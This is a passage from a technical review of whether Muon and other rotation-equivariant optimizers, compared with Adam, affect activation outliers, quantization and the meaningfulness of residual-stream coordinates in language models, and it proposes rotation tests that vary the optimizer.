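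Undirected drift could still shrink the outlier by turning the large component away from its axis, but the turn would have to be large. The example vector from the start, with one coordinate of 30 and 999 of ±1, has a kurtosis of 225. Turning the large component 10 degrees towards a random direction lowers the kurtosis only to about 212, and turning it 45 degrees still leaves about 57. A 45-degree turn would change the weights that read or write the outlying coordinate by roughly three quarters of their length, far more than a short fine-tuning run normally changes them.

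### The distillation study and its correction

In January 2026, *Advancing Model Refinement* tested whether fine-tuning with Muon makes a model easier to quantize. It used distillation, training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to match the output probabilities of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. A third model wrote about 600 practice examples for each of eight benchmarks. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and trains a low-rank correction BA to add to it, here with a rank between 8 and 64. The low rank would not by itself prevent fine-tuning from removing an outlier, since rotating one direction of the residual stream towards another changes each weight matrix by a matrix of rank 2. After fine-tuning, GPTQ rounded the weights to 4 bits and left the activations at 16 bits.

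Before quantization, the study measured kurtosis on 128 samples per benchmark. Weight kurtosis was 4.60 in every case. The activation kurtosis was as follows:

| Benchmark | "Adam" runs | "Muon" runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 159.35 | 160.60 | +1.25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 157.45 | 157.47 | +0.02 |
| HellaSwag | 157.47 | 158.29 | +0.81 |
| MMLU | 151.12 | 148.53 | −2.60 |
| OpenBookQA | 155.74 | 155.19 | −0.56 |
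| PIQA | 159.45 | 159.31 | −0.14 |
| SIQA | 154.83 | 153.72 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 161.26 | 161.34 | +0.08 |

By the paper's count, kurtosis was lower under Muon on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two and tied on two. The paper linked this pattern to its main result, that the Muon models lost less accuracy from quantization on six of the eight benchmarks.

But neither column contains Muon results. According to a correction notice in the second version, the training library DeepSpeed had replaced the chosen optimizer with AdamW, its default, in all the LoRA runs. The notice mentions only the accuracy tables, but the kurtosis values come from the same fine-tuned models. It also warns readers not to rely on the findings about Muon's robustness, although the abstract and conclusion still present them.

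The table still gives a measure of noise, since two sets of AdamW runs with separately chosen hyperparameters differed by up to 1.7% in activation kurtosis. An effect of Muon in this set-up would have to be larger than that to be noticeable. Kurtosis also stayed at around 150 or more in all the fine-tuned models, so a short LoRA run with AdamW does not remove outliers.

### Other fine-tuning experiments

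*Bit-by-Bit*, the April 2026 study of low-precision training, used Muon on pretrained Llama and Mistral models at precisions as low as 2 bits. Muon did no better than AdamW, and the weights in some layers oscillated more around the thresholds between two rounded values. *Bit-by-Bit* offers three untested explanations. One is that rounding dominates the gradient at such low precision, which would leave Muon little useful structure to exploit.

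The paper reports no outlier measurements for Muon. A reduction was unlikely because the method trains each block to reproduce the output of the original full-precision block, including its outliers. Moving them elsewhere in the stream would increase the loss.

A better test would fine-tune one Adam-pretrained model separately with Muon and AdamW, on an ordinary objective, and measure residual-stream activations before and after. The AdamW run is needed because fine-tuning can itself change extreme values. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, compared three Qwen2.5 models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that fine-tuning mainly lowered the peaks in late layers.

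In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained nearly 600 models of 30 to 600 million parameters with AdamW or Muon, then ran about 29,000 fine-tuning experiments on them. They measured how well each model learned the new task and how much it forgot. Their main results don't include outliers, but the models would be suitable for measuring them. On models pretrained with AdamW, fine-tuning with AdamW consistently worked better than fine-tuning with Muon. On models pretrained with Muon, neither was consistently better. So even if fine-tuning with Muon reduced outliers in a model pretrained with AdamW, the model might perform worse than if it had been fine-tuned with AdamW.

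### Production models

The largest Muon models in the experiments described so far had about 1.5 billion parameters. Companies now use Muon on models a thousand times that size. A short search found no published measurements of residual-stream outliers or massive activations in Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4 or any other production model pretrained with Muon or SOAP.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, one with 284 billion parameters trained on 32 trillion tokens and one with 1.6 trillion parameters trained on 33 trillion. Muon trains most of the weights, while AdamW trains the embeddings, the unembedding layer and the RMSNorm gains. Park and colleagues split the weights between the two optimizers in much the same way for their ordinary Muon model, which had an excess kurtosis of 1,575. The symmetry argument therefore doesn't rule out outliers in DeepSeek-V4.

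DeepSeek did encounter outliers of some kind. Both models use mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of several hundred small feed-forward networks, called experts. Sudden jumps in the training loss consistently coincided with outliers in these layers, and the routing seemed to make the outliers worse. DeepSeek used slightly older weights to choose the experts and also limited the size of the hidden units. Each hidden unit is the product of two numbers, and DeepSeek restricted one to between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10, so no unit could exceed about 100 in size. These limits eliminated the outliers without reducing performance.

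DeepSeek doesn't report how large the outliers were. They probably arose inside the feed-forward layers, since limiting the hidden units removed them. Park and colleagues' trillion-token model also had very large values in those layers, despite having no outliers in its residual stream. DeepSeek's experience is therefore weak evidence for or against outliers in the residual stream.

Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models of up to 72 billion parameters with Muon and up to 30 billion with SOAP, but they too reported no outlier statistics, only losses, stability and benchmark scores. They also trained two Muon models for a trillion tokens in MXFP8, an 8-bit format, and most benchmark scores were higher than with 16 bits. These scores are only weak evidence that the activations had few large outliers, because MXFP8 gives each small block of numbers its own scale, which confines the damage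 from a large value to its block, and because there was no AdamW run in MXFP8 for comparison.

Even a low measurement in one of these models would be hard to interpret, because peak activations vary widely for other reasons. Chen and colleagues measured them in 27 open checkpoints from the Qwen, Gemma, Ling and GPT-OSS families, but not in any Kimi or DeepSeek models. The largest activation was about 700,000 in Gemma3-27B and below 1,000 in several Qwen3.5 models. MoE models had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than dense models of similar size in the same family. The peak was 1,512 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, and 35,328 in the dense Qwen3-32B. Peaks also rose with longer training in Ling-mini, from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

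DeepSeek-V4 is an MoE model with a learned attention sink, and either feature could lower its peak activations without Muon. Even both together don't guarantee low peaks, though, since GPT-OSS-20B has both and its peak was 43,008. That value passed the usual test for a massive activation, whereas Qiu and colleagues found only persistently large coordinates in GPT-OSS. The two results may be compatible, because the test doesn't distinguish values that occur at a few tokens from values that occur at most of them.

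NVIDIA's checkpoints would suit a comparison better than a single production model. Khona and colleagues trained two architectures with both AdamW and Muon, and a third with both Muon and SOAP, so measuring kurtosis layer by layer could separate the optimizer's effect from the architecture's.

Newer production models modify Muon in a way that should not affect the residual stream. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) orthogonalizes the query and key updates separately for each attention head and reports better results than with ordinary Muon. Splitting by head divides these matrices' outputs but keeps the stream's coordinates together, so each head's update is still equivariant under rotations of the stream.

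### Attention logits and QK-Clip

Large Muon runs do have a documented problem with extreme values, but it concerns attention logits. A head with query matrix W_Q, key matrix W_K and width c computes the logit between tokens i and j as

logit = (W_Q hᵢ) · (W_K hⱼ) / √c

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the tokens' normalized stream vectors. Because the logit depends on both matrices, doubling each of them quadruples it. Very large logits can lead to entropy collapse, which He and colleagues guarded against under AdamW, so the problem is not unique to Muon. But Muon may encourage the growth because it gives every direction in the two matrices an equally large step, even where the gradient is weak.

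Moonshot AI introduced QK-Clip with its Kimi K2 model to limit large attention logits. When the largest logit in a head exceeds 100, QK-Clip scales down that head's query and key weights. For a largest logit of 250, the required factor is 100/250 = 0.4, so both matrices are multiplied by √0.4 ≈ 0.63. QK-Clip is unnecessary in DeepSeek-V4 because the model applies RMSNorm to the queries and keys just before computing attention. Its heads have a width of 512, so if the gains are near 1, each normalized vector has a length of about √512. Attention divides the dot product of these vectors by √512, so no logit can exceed about √512 ≈ 23.

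Large logits are not evidence of a privileged basis. A logit is a single number for a pair of tokens, and rotating the residual stream together with W_Q and W_K leaves it unchanged. It can also be large when no coordinate is larger than the rest. If a query and a key each have 128 coordinates equal to 10, both vectors have an MMR of 1 and the logit is 12,800/√128 ≈ 1,131. Equivariance therefore does not prevent logits from growing, and QK-Clip does not directly limit outliers in the residual stream.

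Fine-tuning with Muon can leave the largest attention logits almost unchanged. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose largest logit was about 4,800 before any fine-tuning. Between 26 and 28 heads exceeded QK-Clip's threshold, all of them attention-sink heads. After fine-tuning with AdamW, Muon or a Muon variant without momentum, the largest logit was within 1% of its original value. One would expect Muon to leave existing activation outliers in place too, but this result provides little evidence about outliers in the residual stream, because these logits come mainly from biases, constants added to the queries and keys after they are computed from the stream.

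## Whether coordinates carry meaning when outliers are absent

An optimizer that removes outliers makes the coordinates of the residual stream similar in size, but each coordinate could still have its own meaning. The basis would then still be privileged, and researchers could learn things from single coordinates that they could not learn from random directions.

### Large coordinates and meaningful coordinates

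The term "privileged basis" can mean that some coordinates are unusually large, which kurtosis and MMR can detect. It can also mean that individual coordinates align with something outside the vector, such as an interpretable feature of the text or a coordinate of another model. A kurtosis of 3 rules out large outliers, but not such alignment.

For example, suppose that a vector has 1,000 coordinates, each tracking a different feature of the text, such as sentence length or how positive the wording is, and that the features are independent and Gaussian with variance 1 across tokens. A typical vector then has a kurtosis of about 3 and an MMR of about 5, and the neuron-RMS kurtosis is 1. A random rotation changes none of these scores, because it turns independent Gaussians of equal variance into other independent Gaussians of equal variance. But it does change what the coordinates mean. One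 coordinate correlates perfectly with positive wording before the rotation, while the highest correlation for any of the 1,000 coordinates afterwards is only about 3.4/√1000 ≈ 0.11.

Large coordinates can also be meaningless. A coordinate that equals 30 at every token greatly raises kurtosis but carries no information about the text.

Even when a basis matters to a network, different networks may not share it. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) applied random rotations inside an image classifier trained with SGD, froze the rotated layers and retrained the later ones. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. The axes of these layers matter even under SGD because, unlike the residual stream, the layers have a nonlinearity at each neuron. Yet networks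 trained from different seeds did not learn the same neurons. In all but the narrowest networks, the best-matched neurons of two trained networks were less correlated than those of two untrained ones.

### The rotation test on twelve language models

Researchers have tried to pair up the units of separately trained networks since at least *Convergent Learning* (2015). *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) added a comparison with rotated axes. Image networks trained from different seeds matched better in their native coordinates than in rotated ones, and the match worsened steadily as the rotation grew. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' result, since two sets of neurons can be more alike than expected by chance and still be far from identical.

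De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied a similar test to the residual streams of 12 language models from six families. They gave two models the same 627 sentences and averaged each model's activations over the tokens of each sentence. Using 60% of the sentences, they matched every coordinate of one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other. They then measured how well these pairs correlated on held-out sentences, and repeated the procedure after randomly rotating one model's activations. The test allows any pairing and either sign, so it can detect shared axes even though Adam doesn't favor any particular coordinate.

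With Pythia-160M as the reference model, the average correlation was 0.27 in the native coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive for all 12 pairs. One pair, two Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds, had a higher native correlation of 0.30, but rotation lowered it by a similar amount. The correlations after rotation are well above zero, probably because the models respond to many of the same properties of a sentence, so even random mixtures of their coordinates correlate somewhat.

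De Varda and colleagues also looked for coordinates that track known linguistic features. As an upper limit, they trained a rotation to make the best match as strong as possible:

| Feature | Native score minus random score | Models with a positive gap | Score after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical correctness | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
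| Category membership (caterpillars are insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

Native coordinates scored far below the best rotation for every feature, and also when the target was another model. The models represent these features, but mostly in directions that are not coordinate axes. A single rotation fitted to all the features did about as well as a separate rotation for each. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical", meaning that they are neither arbitrary nor the natural axes for these features.

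Training produced most of the alignment. In pairs of Pythia models with different seeds, the gap averaged 0.003 before training, not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. It grew in all five sizes tested, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and grew most after about 60 billion tokens. A short training run might therefore miss much of the effect.

These results do not simply reflect massive activations. De Varda and colleagues excluded the first token, and also the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because the vectors at these positions were often orders of magnitude longer and had inflated the results. Correlation also ignores a coordinate's mean and scale, so in the native basis a large coordinate counts no more than a small one.

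Outlier features at the remaining tokens could still affect the rotated scores. If one coordinate has 30 times the standard deviation of 999 others, it supplies 900/1,899, or nearly half, of the total variance, and a random rotation spreads that variance across all the coordinates. The rotated coordinates then partly duplicate one another and may match the other model less well. De Varda and colleagues standardize each coordinate, which prevents this only if they do it before the rotation. Part of the gap could therefore come from the size of some coordinates rather than their meaning.

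De Varda and colleagues suggest Adam as one possible source of the alignment, but they did not compare optimizers. Hidden units in the feed-forward layers, where the axes are special under any optimizer, may respond to similar features in different models. A residual stream coordinate that gets most of its input from a few of these units may then represent the same features. Adam could encourage such concentrated input because it scales each weight between a hidden unit and a stream coordinate separately. Under an equivariant optimizer, the hidden units could be just as similar across models, but nothing would favour sending a unit's output to a single coordinate.

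### Directions defined by the model's prediction

Some other directions in the residual stream are special because of what the model is about to predict. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) studied 12-layer models with 125 million parameters. The "axis" in the title is the read-out, the direction the unembedding layer uses to score the predicted token. It is generally not a coordinate axis.

Oskin found that the outputs of attention layers lay at angles of 75 to 96 degrees to the read-out at every depth. Turning attention's value vectors 10 degrees towards the read-out damaged predictions 64 times as much as a random turn of the same size. The difference almost vanished when each token kept its own value vector instead of averaging it with other tokens' vectors. Oskin concludes that models keep intermediate content away from the read-out so that mixing information between tokens doesn't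 blur the prediction.

Another of Oskin's experiments bears more directly on whether models share a basis. Oskin aligned two models from different seeds by their read-outs, then compared the directions that each used for intermediate concepts. They were 89.7 degrees apart on average, close to the 91.4 degrees expected for unrelated directions. The same measurement within a single model gave about 20 degrees. Oskin also chose a basis in advance by drawing one at random and adding a training penalty on correlations between its coordinates. Seven of eight runs succeeded, and the models adopted the chosen basis with perplexity 0.4 higher.

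The task therefore seems to leave the orientation of intermediate concepts largely free, which fits the premise that the loss itself favours no axes. But every model was trained with AdamW, so the experiments can't show what a different optimizer would do. The results don't contradict de Varda and colleagues' small positive gap, because aligning two models by their read-outs discards the native coordinates that the gap depends on.

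In a 2026 post on LessWrong, Guda argues that "privileged" should also apply to structure organized around the model's prediction. Guda used the unembedding direction of the predicted token as an anchor and found it 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which activations varied most between prompts. Guda then removed the anchor direction and ranked the remaining directions by variance. In ten instruction-tuned models, scrambling the highest-variance group at every generation step changed the first token for 64% of prompts. Scrambling the next group usually left the first few tokens unchanged, and the output first diverged after about 5.6 tokens on average. Scrambling a random group of 12 directions changed the output after about 23 tokens.

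These differences suggest that the groups have different functions, but Guda notes that the random control is imperfect. High-variance directions contain more of the activation's variation, so scrambling them usually disturbs the activation more.

Neither Guda's results nor Oskin's angles between activations and unembedding directions help identify the optimizer's effect. Rotating the residual stream rotates both the activations and the unembedding directions, so the angles between them stay the same. An equivariant optimizer could therefore produce this kind of structure as easily as Adam.

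### A test that varies the optimizer

The missing experiment is to run the rotation test on pairs of models trained with different optimizers. One would train several seeds of the same architecture with AdamW and several with an equivariant optimizer, on the same data and to the same loss. This would test whether the gap between native and rotated scores is smaller for pairs trained with the equivariant optimizer.

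For a fully equivariant set-up, the symmetry argument predicts an average gap of exactly zero. Let X and Y be the activations of two models on the same inputs, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. Let s(X, Y) be the matching score, and let Q be any rotation.

1. By the symmetry argument, training is as likely to produce XQ as X.
2. The models have independent seeds, so Y gives no information about which rotated version of X training produced.
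3. The pairs (X, Y) and (XQ, Y) are therefore equally likely, and s(X, Y) has the same distribution as s(XQ, Y).

Individual pairs can still have a positive or negative gap by chance, but we can also use the argument to test a single pair. If we compute the score for the native coordinates and for 99 random rotations, the native score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it should come first only 1% of the time.

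The derivation requires only X to come from an equivariant set-up, so Y could be an ordinary model trained with Adam, as long as we rotate only X. A first test could therefore compare Park and colleagues' published OSP model with Pythia-160M, rotating only the OSP model, without any new training. If the OSP set-up is fully symmetric, the model's native coordinates should do no better than rotated ones. If they did better, it would mean that the axes carry some meaning despite the near-Gaussian kurtosis. This result would be informative even though OSP changes more than the optimizer.

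Standardizing the coordinates before the rotation could produce a misleading gap because it would treat the native axes differently from the rotated ones, so the test should rotate the raw activations. Repeating the test on AdamW models without the largest coordinates would then show how much of the gap comes from outliers. The models must also not share any initial or frozen weights, which could align their axes under any optimizer. In image models with residual streams, Brown and colleagues found that giving two networks the same two frozen early blocks made their later neurons match much better.

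A positive gap for AdamW pairs and a zero gap for fully equivariant pairs would show that an equivariant set-up prevents meaningful axes as well as outliers. The difference could be attributed to the optimizer alone only if the AdamW models also had a single shared gain and the same embedding set-up. A clear gap in the supposedly equivariant models would mean that one of the symmetry argument's premises was false.

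Results for ordinary Muon models are harder to predict, because their gains and embeddings usually break the symmetry. AdamW models with He and colleagues' Outlier Protected block have few outliers, so they would also be useful to test. A positive gap in these models would show that Adam can give coordinates meaning without making them unusually large.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, trained GPT-2 models of about 30 and 50 million parameters that could be used for part of this test. They trained with AdamW and with Muon, using five datasets and five random seeds, and tuned each optimizer's learning rate separately. To connect two models by a path of low loss, they learned a rotation that aligned the models' residual streams, but they did not compare native with randomly rotated coordinates. The learned rotations might also be informative. If AdamW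 gives different models similar axes, the rotation between two AdamW models should be closer to a reordering of coordinates with some signs flipped than the rotation between two Muon models. But these runs used only about a billion tokens each, and most of the growth in the Pythia models came after 60 billion, so a small gap between native and rotated coordinates in both groups would not settle the question.
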